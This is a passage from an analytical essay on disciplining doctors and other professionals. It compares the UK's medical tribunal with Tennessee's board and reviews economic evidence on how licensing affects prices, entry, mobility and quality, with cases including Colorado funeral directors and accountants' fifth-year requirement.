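In 1976, a court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in England, of forging prescriptions to get the opioid pethidine for himself. He paid a fine and had treatment for addiction. The General Medical Council (GMC) sent him a warning letter and let him keep practicing without restrictions. By 1998 he had murdered more than 200 patients, mostly older women and usually with injections of diamorphine (medical heroin). The GMC struck him off only in February 2000, after he had received a life sentence for 15 of the murders.

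A harsher penalty in 1976 might not have saved Shipman's victims. He had forged prescriptions to feed an addiction, which gave little sign that he would kill anyone, and he could have returned to work after a year's suspension. A ban on handling controlled drugs might have made the murders harder, though LaPaglia evaded a similar restriction in Tennessee.

Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Shipman murders, examined the General Medical Council (GMC) in her fifth report in 2004. She said its culture had "focused too much on being fair to doctors", according to The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*. She recommended explicit standards for each stage of a case and a separate body to hear the evidence. Other scandals also suggested that the GMC was too lenient. For example, it never disciplined two psychiatrists who had sexually abused patients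 over twenty years.

### The UK tribunal

Laypeople now hold half the seats on the GMC's governing council. When the GMC finishes an investigation, two case examiners, one a doctor and one a layperson, have to agree on what to do. They can close the case, issue a warning or agree restrictions, known as undertakings, with the doctor under investigation. They send the most serious cases to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which opened in 2012. The GMC funds the tribunal and prosecutes the cases, but it doesn't decide them.

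A panel has three members, usually a lawyer who chairs it, another layperson and a doctor. Doctors can be in the majority when the chair isn't a lawyer. Allensworth and Gallagher looked at 152 cases from the six months before the pandemic lockdown of March 2020 and found that laypeople had a majority in 108 and doctors in 42. Members apply for the job and are paid. They receive several days of training, compared with two hours for the Tennessee board member who led the deliberations on LaPaglia.

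At a hearing, the panel first decides what happened, on the balance of probabilities. It then decides whether the doctor is fit to practice now, taking into account any treatment or retraining since the misconduct. Finally, it considers a penalty, which can be conditions on the doctor's work, suspension for up to a year, or erasure from the register. Doctors can apply to return five years after erasure, but only 6 of the 27 who applied in 2018 and 2019 succeeded.

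Panels must also follow published guidance on penalties, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores it. The guidance has long steered panels toward suspension or erasure for sexual misconduct. According to BOA's *Guidance for MPTS Tribunals* (2025), the version that took effect in November 2025 is the first to set out the range of penalties to expect in different types of case, depending on whether the doctor poses a low, medium or high risk to the public.

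In the UK, unlike in the United States, a court can also increase a penalty. Both the GMC and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, can appeal against penalties they consider too lenient. Pulse's *GMC has launched 60 appeals against fitness-to-practise decisions in last decade* reports that, of the 54 GMC appeals that had concluded since 2016, the GMC won 41, lost nine and withdrew four.

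Doctors' organizations want the General Medical Council (GMC) to lose its right to appeal tribunal decisions, largely because of the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in a hospital with serious failings of its own. The tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off instead, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and she later returned to unrestricted practice. In 2018 the government said it would abolish the GMC's right of appeal. This year it proposed to keep it, and the British Medical Association (BMA) began legal action in June, according to Healthcare Management's *'Profound concern' over GMC 'policy reversal'*. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) announced a second consultation on the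 GMC's powers, which opened on December 3.

### Katie McAllister

Allensworth and Gallagher compare LaPaglia with Katie McAllister, a doctor in Scotland, to show how the tribunal works. In May 2015, a friend of McAllister's was nervous about getting a tattoo, and McAllister gave her an opioid painkiller and a sedative from her own prescriptions. The friend died that night of a suspected overdose. Police searching McAllister's home also found vials of midazolam, a sedative used in surgery. A court acquitted her of culpable homicide in 2017 but convicted her of supplying one drug and possessing another.

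The tribunal service had barred her from working while the criminal case continued. In November 2017, a panel accepted her story that she had taken the midazolam home from work by accident. It still suspended her and required her to prove she was fit to practice before she returned. The GMC then learned that the vials came from different batches, which suggested she had taken them on several occasions. It also learned that she had given her friend more painkillers at the tattoo parlor. In 2020, another panel reviewed her whole record and found five of the factors the guidance lists as reasons for erasure, any one of which might have been enough. It removed her from the register.

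LaPaglia, by contrast, kept practicing after his first drug case, and the panel that reinstated him in 2019 didn't have his full record.

The comparison is less useful as evidence about who should sit on a panel. Three of the six panels that dealt with McAllister had two doctors and one layperson, the same balance as LaPaglia's. McAllister also misled her first panel, much as LaPaglia misled his. The GMC corrected the mistake because it kept investigating and brought the new evidence to a hearing. Any board with enough money and the will to do so could do the same, even one made up entirely of doctors.

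### Tennessee and the UK compared

Allensworth and Gallagher also compared the two systems more systematically, reading 264 disciplinary cases from Tennessee's medical board over five years and 218 from the UK tribunal in 2019 and 2020. They called a penalty severe if it stopped the doctor from practicing, even temporarily. Severe penalties included suspensions, revocations, and Tennessee settlements in which doctors gave up their licenses or retired.

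| Type of case | Severe penalties in Tennessee | Severe penalties in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 56% | 88% |
| Sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Fraud | 63% | 89% |

All three differences are too large to be likely by chance. Tennessee was the harsher of the two only for doctors' own misuse of drugs or alcohol, and there were just 15 such cases. Across the United States, 39 percent of the penalties that boards imposed in 2019 and 2020 were severe.

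Allensworth and Gallagher argue that their method understates the gap, because a quiet retirement is easier on a doctor than erasure after a public hearing. Between 2016 and 2020, Tennessee revoked licenses in 4.8 percent of its cases, while the UK tribunal erased doctors from the register in 27.5 percent.

But the two sets of cases differ in seriousness. Tennessee's include minor matters that ended in a fine or reprimand, often by agreement. In the UK, case examiners deal with most minor matters themselves, so the tribunal sees mainly serious ones. It would impose a high share of severe penalties even if it were no stricter than Tennessee's board.

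Figures in the General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) allow a fairer comparison. In 2020, case examiners issued 59 warnings and agreed 52 sets of undertakings. Tribunals issued 17 warnings, imposed conditions on 14 doctors, suspended 52 and erased 43. Of these 237 penalties, 95, or 40 percent, were severe, which is almost the same as the American national figure and lower than Tennessee's. The calculation is rough because it includes some undertakings that concern a doctor's health rather than misconduct and leaves out doctors who left the register voluntarily. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between 56 and 88 percent comes from which cases reach the tribunal.

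The result for sexual misconduct is stronger, because the GMC treats it as among the cases most likely to need a tribunal. Tennessee revoked the doctor's license in only a third of its sexual misconduct cases. In a later UK study of hearings from August 2023 to August 2024, the tribunal struck off about 30 of the 46 doctors whose sexual misconduct had made them unfit to practice, and suspended the rest.

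### Does the UK remove more dangerous doctors?

In 2018, Tennessee imposed severe penalties on a larger share of its doctors than the UK did, about 1 in 535 compared with 1 in 1,300. (Allensworth and Gallagher give these rates as 0.02 and 0.008 percent, but the correct figures are about 0.19 and 0.08 percent.) A patient who wants bad doctors removed might reasonably prefer Tennessee's record.

Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct to punish. Doctors in the UK's National Health Service have little to gain from unnecessary operations or from selling prescriptions, and the country has had no opioid crisis on the American scale. Improper prescribing made up a large share of the Tennessee cases and almost none of the British ones. Tennessee's board also received one complaint for every seven doctors, while the GMC received one for every 30. Severe penalties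 equaled 2.3 percent of complaints in the UK and 1.3 percent in Tennessee, so the UK was stricter relative to complaints.

That reply is plausible, but complaints are a poor measure of misconduct. The GMC made initial decisions on 25 percent more concerns in 2025 than in the year before, and misconduct is unlikely to have risen that much in a year. The GMC doesn't fully understand the increase. Nobody can say which system catches more misconduct without knowing how much occurs in each place.

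Harsher discipline doesn't necessarily make patients safer. Removing a doctor from the register protects patients only if that doctor would have harmed someone, and otherwise they lose a doctor. Allensworth and Gallagher acknowledge that a harsher result isn't proof of a better system. A more useful study would follow doctors in each country who return to work after discipline and count how many offend again.

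It would also help to know which part of the British system matters, because the UK changed who sits on panels, how members are trained, what rules they follow and who can appeal, and any of these could explain a difference in results. A simple test would compare penalties from doctor-majority panels with those from lay-majority panels. Allensworth and Gallagher report how common each type of panel was, but not whether their decisions differed.

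### Criticism of the UK system

Some of the tribunal's critics think it is too lenient. RCS England's *Urgent reform urged after nearly 1 in 4 sexual misconduct rulings fail* (2025) reports that, in the study of sexual misconduct hearings, the GMC had asked for erasure in 11 of the 16 cases that ended in suspension. The tribunal never imposed a harsher sanction than the GMC had requested. RCS England is the surgeons' professional college, so doctors were calling for harsher treatment of doctors. The researchers want panels to give less weight to remorse and character references, which resemble the evidence that swayed the board in LaPaglia's case. BMJ Group's *Sanctions are inconsistent and overly reliant on subjective evidence, say experts* adds that panels lack specialist training in sexual offenses, and that accused doctors often have full legal support while victims are not eligible for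 any.

Doctors complain more about the process. Cases take close to two years on average, and 180 have been open for three years or more, according to the MDU, an organization that defends doctors. Some delay is hard to avoid because the GMC often waits for the police or a coroner to finish. But the delay is hard on innocent doctors and leaves patients waiting for an answer. The tribunal can restrict a doctor's work in the meantime, and in 2025 it did so in 284 of the 350 new cases it considered for interim restrictions.

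An investigation can do serious harm even if it ends without a penalty. Sridharan Suresh, an anesthetist, killed himself in May 2018, hours after the GMC emailed him about an investigation. His family sued, but in July 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that the GMC has no duty of care to the doctors it investigates, so they can't sue it for treating them carelessly. Pye (2026), in *Family of doctor who took his own life under GMC investigation appeal*, reports that the family, with the BMA's support, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The GMC now tries to call doctors before sending a formal letter, and it can pause a case while a doctor gets treatment. Neither change makes the GMC less likely to remove a dangerous doctor.

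Black doctors are also overrepresented in tribunal cases. They made up 7.3 percent of the register in 2025 but 13.8 percent of doctors in completed cases (22 of 160). The GMC analyzed ten years of cases and found no reliable independent link between outcomes and characteristics such as ethnicity, according to Fitness to Practise News' *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics, most closely linked to* (2026). Outcomes depended mainly on the type and severity of the allegation, any criminal conviction, and who had reported the doctor.

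This is reassuring about how the GMC decides cases, but it doesn't show that the right people are reported. *Fair to refer?* (2019), an earlier study for the GMC by Atewologun and Kline, addressed the finding that employers referred ethnic minority doctors at about twice the rate of white doctors. If a hospital reports a black doctor for something it would settle informally with a white one, a tribunal can treat both groups identically and still discipline more black doctors, and adjusting for who made the report would hide part of the problem.

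### British Columbia

British Columbia's Professional Governance Act, passed in 2018, kept the existing regulators of engineers, foresters and several other occupations but put a government office above them. The law followed a review of the province's reliance on professionals paid by companies to assess environmental risks, a practice heavily criticized after a dam at the Mount Polley mine failed in 2014. The office's superintendent can investigate how a regulator does its job and order changes. The law also requires professionals to report colleagues who pose a serious risk, and forbids retaliation against those who report.

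The superintendent has stronger powers than the Quebec office that overlooked the failings of that province's engineering order, but those powers will help only if the superintendent examines the quality of investigations. Engineers still hold most of the seats on their regulator's council.

The province went further with health professions. In 2019, Harry Cayton, a former head of the UK's Professional Standards Authority, published a critical review of the province's dental regulator and recommended changes to the whole system. The Health Professions and Occupations Act of 2022 replaces elected board members with appointed ones, divides seats equally between professionals and the public, and moves disciplinary hearings to independent panels. Some doctors object that the act gives politicians too much influence over their regulators.

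The results so far are mostly administrative. The province merged its 15 health regulators into six by 2024 and scheduled the health law to take effect in April 2026, too recently to show whether misconduct has fallen. The engineering law has been in force longer, but a rise in complaints wouldn't show whether misconduct has risen or fallen, because the duty to report should produce more complaints even if engineers behave better.

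### Who sits on American boards

Having more public members on American medical boards made no clear difference to how often the boards disciplined doctors between 1993 and 2003, according to a 2010 study by Law and Hansen that tested whether laypeople make discipline stricter. Larger boards, boards with more staff and boards organized independently of the state government disciplined doctors more often.

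McIntosh and colleagues are more optimistic, and list members who aren't physicians among the features associated with more severe discipline. Allensworth and Gallagher accept Law and Hansen's result but think it is weak evidence about a system like the UK's. Doctors dominated virtually all the boards in the study, so it compared boards with a few public members to boards with slightly more. A lone layperson may defer to the doctors. The objection is fair, but the case for a lay majority then rests largely on the UK, where so much else changed at the same time. The finding on staff is easier to act on, since a state can hire investigators without changing who sits on the board.

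HRRI's *Occupational Licensing Board Structures and Decision-Making Taxonomy*, published in July 2026, describes the first national dataset on how American licensing boards are organized. The dataset classifies boards but does not measure how well they work. Researchers could match it with disciplinary records to repeat Law and Hansen's test across many occupations.

New York has separate medical boards for licensing and discipline, but doctors hold a majority on the disciplinary panels too, so separation alone doesn't stop the profession from judging itself. Allensworth and Gallagher propose that each state create a single tribunal for all its professions, with a lawyer, a layperson and one member of the relevant profession on each panel. The licensing board would still write the rules. Since it could no longer decide each case as it liked, it would have a reason to state clearly what penalties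 misconduct should carry.

Their tribunal would also end negotiated settlements, which would be expensive. If a state disciplines 100 professionals a year, 90 of them by settlement, and a full hearing costs $50,000, hearing every case would raise the cost of hearings from $500,000 to $5 million. A cheaper rule would allow settlements for minor offenses but require a hearing for sexual misconduct, fraud and drug dealing. Delaware has published a range of penalties for specific offenses, which is cheaper still.

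### Reports, records and whistleblowers

None of these tribunals can act on misconduct that nobody reports. The patients Shipman killed couldn't complain, and most of their families trusted him. In March 1998, a doctor at a nearby practice told the local coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated for a few weeks and found nothing, but they hadn't checked whether Shipman had a criminal record or asked the GMC about him. He killed three more patients before his arrest.

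Many American states require doctors to report dangerous colleagues. This duty gives an honest doctor an excuse for speaking up, but it is hard to enforce because the board would have to prove what a doctor who stayed silent knew. Lawyers have similar rules, but only about 10 percent of complaints against lawyers come from other lawyers, including judges. A duty to report probably works better for hospitals, which keep records of what they knew and have more to lose from a fine.

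Public records help people who already have a reason to look. Smith's report recommended a permanent electronic record that would follow doctors from job to job, with restrictions available online, according to Digital Health. Tribunal decisions are now on the GMC's website, but warnings stay there for only a year. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards runs a free site, docinfo.org, that shows board discipline from every state. A site like this wouldn't have exposed Shipman, whose 1976 warning was a private letter, and docinfo.org can't show private letters to American doctors. Employers and boards need access to such letters even if the public doesn't.

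People who report misconduct also need protection from the person they report. In 2009, two nurses at a small hospital in Winkler County, Texas, wrote anonymously to the state medical board about a doctor's treatment of patients. The sheriff, a friend of the doctor, obtained a copy of the complaint and identified the nurses. The hospital fired them, and prosecutors charged them with a felony for misusing official information. The prosecutors dropped one case, and a jury quickly acquitted the other nurse. The nurses shared a $750,000 settlement, and the sheriff and the doctor were convicted over the retaliation. But the nurses had already lost their jobs, and a colleague who saw what happened to them might well have decided not to report misconduct.

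Federal law offers whistleblowers more when the government is a victim. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against programs such as Medicare can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. A lawsuit of this kind finally stopped Farid Fata, the Michigan cancer doctor. The reward doesn't help a nurse who sees a doctor assault a patient, because there may be no false bill to sue over. In those cases, a state would have to punish retaliation itself and keep complainants' names from anyone who might use them to retaliate.

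## Does licensing raise prices and restrict entry, and what does the public gain?

Better discipline would make a license worth more to the public, but even where a board never disciplines anyone, licensing raises prices for clients and leads people who want to join the occupation to spend time and money on training or give up. In theory, the higher incomes also give practitioners a reason to stay honest, so licensing might improve conduct. Economists have measured the effects on prices and entry fairly well and the quality of the work less well. Very few have measured ethical conduct at all.

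### Separating the license from the worker

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that licensed workers in the United States earn about 30 percent more than unlicensed ones. Licensed workers are also older, better educated and more likely to belong to a union, so many of them would earn more than unlicensed workers even without a license. Researchers have three main ways to separate the effect of licensing from the effect of these differences.

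One way to estimate how licensing affects wages is to compare states that treat the same occupation differently. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. If dental assistants earn $2 an hour more in Minnesota, but workers in other occupations also earn $1 more there, the license can explain at most the remaining $1. This comparison fails if Minnesota licensed dental assistants because they were already well paid and well organized.

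Another approach is to follow an occupation before and after a state changes its law, using other states to estimate what would have happened without the change. If outcomes shift when the law does, coincidence is a less likely explanation. But states rarely abolish a license, and when they introduce one they usually exempt existing practitioners, so the effect may take years to appear.

The third method is to compare neighboring counties on either side of a state border. They share a local economy, and the law may be the main difference between them. But most Americans don't live in such counties, and workers and clients can cross the border.

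### Pay and the number of workers

Kleiner and Soltas compared states using survey answers from more than 600,000 workers, leaving out occupations that every state licenses. They estimated that fully licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cuts the number of workers by 29 percent. (The last figure is a logarithmic estimate, which converts to exactly 25 percent.) If a state had 1,000 opticians earning $20 an hour, licensing them would leave about 750 earning $23. Each would work slightly longer, but clients would still get almost a quarter fewer hours of service.

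The wage estimate hardly changes when Kleiner and Soltas vary the comparison. The employment estimate is less stable, as these exact conversions show.

| Comparison | Fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 25% |
| Only large differences in licensing between states | 18% |
| Only states in the same region | 18% |
| Adjusted for each state's mix of jobs and people | 16% |
| Only similar occupations in the same state | 8%, which could be chance |

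The last row is a weakness, because similar occupations in the same state are arguably the fairest comparison. Licensing probably reduces the number of workers, but by less than the headline figure.

*How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) reached a similar result by comparing counties along state borders. Blair and Chung measured each occupation's share of local workers relative to schoolteachers, a large group found almost everywhere, and estimated that licensing reduces that share by 17 to 27 percent. Their border counties lie in fewer than twenty states. They also counted an occupation as licensed in a state when at least half its workers there reported a license, which must misclassify some occupations.

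Workers who can't enter a licensed occupation have to look for other jobs, and they may push down pay there. Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries* quotes a border study by the economist Samuel Dodini, who found that licensed workers earned about 8 percent more than people doing the same job across the state line. But when the licensed share of workers with similar skills rose by 10 percentage points, earnings fell by 1.6 to 2.3 percent across all occupations. The losses were larger for women, black workers and Hispanic immigrants. (*Reason* is a libertarian magazine that opposes most licensing.)

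A license can also help people whom employers would otherwise distrust. Blair (2022), in *New Frontiers in Occupational Licensing Research*, describes work with Chung that found black men gained more from a license than white men did, but only in occupations that bar people with felony convictions. The difference was larger in states that stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Employers seem to treat the license as proof of a clean record. This is one of the few estimates of the value of a character requirement, though it measures employers' beliefs about license holders, not the holders' conduct.

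About 22 percent of workers in the European Union report having a license, close to the American share. Koumenta and Pagliero, who collected that figure, estimated that a license raises pay there by about 4 percent, much less than Kleiner and Soltas found in the United States. In 2004, Germany stopped requiring a master craftsman's certificate to run a business in 53 of 94 crafts, including tiling. Rostam-Afschar (2014) found that many more people then started businesses in those crafts. In 2020, the government restored the requirement in 12 of them, including tiling, partly because it worried about poor work and a lack of apprentices.

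### Do clients think the higher price is worth it?

If licensing improves a service, clients should be willing to pay more for it. Kleiner and Soltas used this idea to estimate who gains and who loses. They estimate that when licensing raises the price of a job by $10, clients value the service about $8 more, so they lose about $2. Workers lose more because their higher wages don't make up for the required training. Altogether, licensing reduces the benefit that workers and clients get from the occupation by about 12 percent. Workers bear 70 percent of the loss and clients 30 percent.

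The $8 suggests that clients do get something for most of the extra money, although campaigners often say that licensing raises prices and does nothing for quality. However, the method assumes that clients know what they are buying and that nobody else is affected. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that the first assumption could fail for plumbers and the second for construction workers, whose mistakes can injure passersby. Clients could also overvalue licensing, paying more because they wrongly assume that a board has removed the dishonest practitioners.

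These results come from occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians and electricians, and they can't simply be applied to doctors and lawyers. Kleiner and Soltas found that clients valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that trend extends to occupations that every state licenses, licensing raises what clients are willing to pay in those occupations by about 50 percent, and the public gains overall. This extrapolates beyond the data, but it is a good reason not to use findings about opticians as evidence against licensing surgeons.

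### Moving to another state

State licenses can also make it harder for workers to move between states. Michigan requires three years of education and training for a security guard's license, while some states require only 11 days. Johnson and Kleiner, in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, compared occupations with state-specific exams to those with national ones. In an early version of the study, workers who faced state-specific exams were 36 percent less likely to move between states than members of other occupations, and national exams made no difference. Lawyers moved more often when states agreed to recognize each other's licenses.

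The 36 percent reduction amounts to a small number of moves, because few people move between states in any year. If 15 of every 1,000 workers would otherwise have moved, about five fewer do. In the published version, Johnson and Kleiner (2020) conclude that licensing explains only a small part of the long decline in migration. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they assumed a 20 percent effect and estimated that licensing explains about 4 percent of the decline. Population aging explains 10 percent.

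Other studies have found smaller effects on moves between states. An article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the evidence mixed, citing one study in which nurses didn't move more after their states agreed to recognize each other's licenses, and another in which similar policies for teachers raised moves out of state by only 0.02 percent. The article's own model also found only weak effects. But it covered whole state populations, in which most workers need no license, and it took each state's licensing rate from a poll of 9,850 people, about 200 per state. It could easily have missed a moderate effect on licensed workers.

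If different state rules are the main obstacle for practitioners who move between states, states can remove it without giving up licensing, by adopting a shared exam or recognizing each other's licenses. Boards could still discipline practitioners, provided that states share their disciplinary records.

### Home repairs ordered online

Most studies of licensing have little information about individual jobs. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses data on more than a million requests that customers posted on a website for home services such as painting and renovation. Professionals replied with price quotes, and customers could also see their reviews and any license the website had verified.

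The website took about six days to verify a license, so Farronato and colleagues could compare the same professional's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, while a first review raised those chances immediately. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home improvement services, fewer than 1 percent listed licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61 percent were sure that the person they hired was licensed, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. Some customers may have ignored the badge because they assumed everyone was licensed.

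Farronato and colleagues then compared states with stricter and looser requirements, adjusting for details such as the size of the house. Where requirements were stricter, there were fewer bids and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. The published version (Farronato et al., 2024) adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes.

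Licensing also leaves some customers unable to find anyone to hire. Blair and Mischa Fisher studied 21 million transactions on Angi, another home services site, and measured how often a search produced at least one professional willing to take the job. Along state borders, a license requirement lowered that rate from about 60 percent to 44 percent. Customers searched just as often, so the shortage came from the supply of workers. When New Jersey began licensing swimming pool contractors, the rate for pool jobs there fell by 13 percentage points in the same year and stayed down for the next two years.

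Some people who can't find a licensed worker will do the job themselves. This may explain why Carroll and Gaston found in 1981 that states with tighter restrictions on the number of electricians had more accidental electrocutions. The correlation is old, and the difference between states could have had other causes, but a study that looks only at work by licensed electricians would miss accidents caused by people doing their own wiring.

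Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of honesty. A plumber who replaces a working part and lies about it may get five stars from a grateful customer. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that customers can't rate what they don't notice, such as a hidden danger, and that their data might miss very rare but serious mistakes. They also cite earlier studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and physicians that found that stricter licensing had no effect on quality or lowered it. Those studies mostly measured service, access or skill. They give good reason to doubt that requiring more training improves the work, but they can't show whether licensing reduces fraud.

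### Nurse practitioners and child checkups

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and treat patients. All states license them, but some require a doctor to supervise them or limit what they may prescribe. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to estimate what these limits cost, and found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16 percent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests the two groups were competing for some of the same patients.

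Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that letting nurses work independently made care worse, on measures including infant deaths and the price of malpractice insurance. Infant deaths are a crude measure of the quality of a child's annual checkup, because very few such deaths depend on it. Insurance prices are a better measure, because insurers have money at stake if independent nurses make more mistakes.

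Not every study finds lower prices. Slides from NCSBN (2024), the national association of nursing boards, mention a study by Stange in which wider power to prescribe had little effect on prices or on how much care patients used. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, an article in the *Southern Economic Journal*, compared surveys from before and after states granted nurse practitioners independence and found that parents rated their children's health more highly afterward. These ratings aren't medical assessments, though, and easier appointments might make some parents feel better about a child's health without changing it.

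A doctor who supervises a nurse practitioner might also notice misconduct, such as selling prescriptions. The NCSBN slides mention one study in which nurse practitioners' power to prescribe was associated with 8 percent fewer prescriptions overall, whereas widespread overprescribing would have raised the total. But a few corrupt practitioners would hardly change that total. Independent nurse practitioners can also still lose their licenses for misconduct.

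### Colorado's funeral directors

In 1983 Colorado abolished its license for funeral directors, a very unusual step. Brandon Pizzola and Alexander Tabarrok studied the results in a 2017 paper, which they summarized for the Cato Institute. Before the change, funeral workers' wages in Colorado were close to those elsewhere and followed the same trend. Afterward they grew more slowly for about seven years, until they were about 11 percent below wages elsewhere.

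To check whether something else had affected wages in Colorado when the state stopped licensing funeral workers, Pizzola and Tabarrok compared those workers with others in the state. They again found that licensing had raised wages by 11 percent. A third comparison, with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled Colorado before the change, gave between 8 and 19 percent. Funeral prices fell by nearly 15 percent after licensing ended, or about $750 on a $5,000 funeral.

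Cremation also became more common in Colorado than elsewhere. Earlier research by Harrington and Krynski found that funeral directors who must train as embalmers seem to steer customers toward burials, which cost more. If licensed directors had been doing this in Colorado, abolishing the license may have reduced a mild form of the self-interest that licensing is supposed to prevent. Lower prices could also have changed what families chose, so the cremation figures are at most weak evidence of steering.

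Colorado is now bringing the license back. In 2023, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at the Return to Nature funeral home in Penrose, and newspapers pointed out that no other state left funeral workers unlicensed. In Marginal Revolution's *Colorado’s Funeral Mistake* (2026), Tabarrok replies that there is no evidence abuses were worse in Colorado. Similar crimes have happened in states with strict licensing, and a 1990 state review found incidents of malpractice "but no widespread pattern of abuse." He adds that nobody needs training to know such acts are wrong, and that a 40-year prison sentence should be enough to deter them.

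Tabarrok is right about the training, but his other points are weaker. There is no evidence that abuse was worse in Colorado, but that is mainly because nobody has compared rates between states. It may have been worse. Families can't see what happens to a body after they leave, so a review that depends on known incidents could miss a lot of abuse. A long prison sentence also deters only people who expect to be caught. The case for closer oversight of funeral homes is therefore fairly strong, but it supports inspections as much as licenses.

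The new law mostly concerns training. The Colorado General Assembly's *Regulate Mortuary Science Occupations* (2024) requires new funeral directors to have a degree from an accredited mortuary school and a year of workplace experience, pass an exam and undergo a criminal background check. Renewal requires six hours of continuing education, including one on ethics. People already in the business can get a provisional license with 4,000 hours of work experience. Employers must also tell the state when they fire or discipline someone for breaking the law's rules, which may be the most useful provision for detecting misconduct.

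Colorado's licensing requirement for funeral workers takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Funeral Workers Face Jan. 1 Licensing Deadline Under New Law* (2026) reports that advocates still want stronger inspections and enforcement. *Colorado restores access to funeral home inspection reports* (Franz and Woods, 2026) describes how a 2024 bill that was supposed to restore trust in the industry also closed inspection reports to the public, though the state has since reopened them. A recent inspection report is probably more useful to a family choosing a funeral home than knowing that the director once passed an exam.

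The Institute for Justice uses the Colorado study as an example in *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits*, part of its case against licensing. The study is much better evidence of the costs than of the limited benefits, because it measured wages, prices and the kind of funeral people bought, but not how funeral homes treated the dead.

### Where licensing saved lives

The strongest evidence that a license can protect the public comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Midwives then attended a large share of American births, and many had no formal training. States and cities began to require licenses at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences in timing and found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Roughly 700 mothers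 died for every 100,000 births, so licensing would have prevented about 50 of those deaths.

Places that licensed midwives may also have been improving public health in other ways, and the effects of those changes are hard to separate fully from the effect of licensing. Still, the finding is plausible because some midwives didn't know how to prevent infection, the lessons they needed were short, and a mistake could kill. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2023) later reported long-term health benefits from midwifery laws. A modern optician's customers face much smaller risks, and an extra year of training for someone who already knows the job is likely to bring much less benefit.

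The evidence from modern doctors is weaker. Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2023), in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*, studied nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. For each additional standard deviation in a doctor's exam scores, the odds that a patient died in the hospital were 5 to 6 percent lower. If 30 of every 1,000 patients would die under an average scorer, between one and two fewer would die under a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher, a small difference for each patient that is still important across a health system.

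Several of the researchers worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and benefits from evidence that it is valid, so independent researchers should try to repeat the result. High scorers may also train and work at better hospitals, and adjustments can't fully remove that advantage. The result supports the idea that exam scores reflect medical skill. But the study, like the Step 3 study of discipline, covers only doctors who passed, so it can't show how many patients the pass mark protects.

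Farronato and colleagues cite another exception to the usual findings on quality. Larsen (2015) found that stricter teacher licensing improved some results, mainly in high-income areas. Wealthier districts probably have more applicants to choose from, so they lose less when the rules shrink the pool.

All these gains come from better or more carefully chosen training. A midwife who washes her hands because she was trained to is more competent, and her patients are safer, but the mortality figures don't measure whether she is also more honest about her fees.

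### A fifth year of college for accountants

American accounting offers an unusually clear test of what happens when an occupation raises its requirements. Becoming a certified public accountant (CPA) used to require a bachelor's degree, usually 120 credit hours, plus the national CPA exam and some work experience. Florida raised the education requirement to 150 hours in 1983. The profession's national association urged other states to do the same, and nearly all did over the next three decades.

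The extra 30 credit hours take about a year of full-time study. Supporters argued that accounting had become more complicated and that better-educated accountants would serve the public better. But in many states, candidates who had already taken the required accounting classes could often fill the fifth year with courses outside accounting, such as film history or beginner's Spanish.

States adopted the rule at different times, but candidates in every state took the same exam. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used this to separate the rule's effect from national trends, such as growing demand for accountants. He found that the rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15 percent and deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones.

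The second finding matters most. Suppose 1,000 people would take the exam under the old rule, 200 of them excellent. If the fifth year deters 15 percent of the excellent candidates and 15 percent of the rest, 850 remain, 170 of them excellent. The share is still one in five, so an employer who hires at random gets the same average quality as before but has fewer people to choose from. The public can benefit only if the extra courses make the remaining 850 better at their jobs.

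Barrios found no sign that they did. Accountants who qualified under the rule had careers much like those of other CPAs, left public accounting at similar rates, and wrote no better. The cost of qualifying could be large. A student who pays $10,000 in tuition and gives up a year's salary of $55,000 is $65,000 worse off before starting work, although some employers pay part of the tuition and some students finish early.

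The rule also affects some candidates more than others. A fifth year of study is easier to afford for students whose parents can help. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) found that the rule reduced the number of new minority CPAs by about 26 percent, a considerably larger fall than among other candidates.

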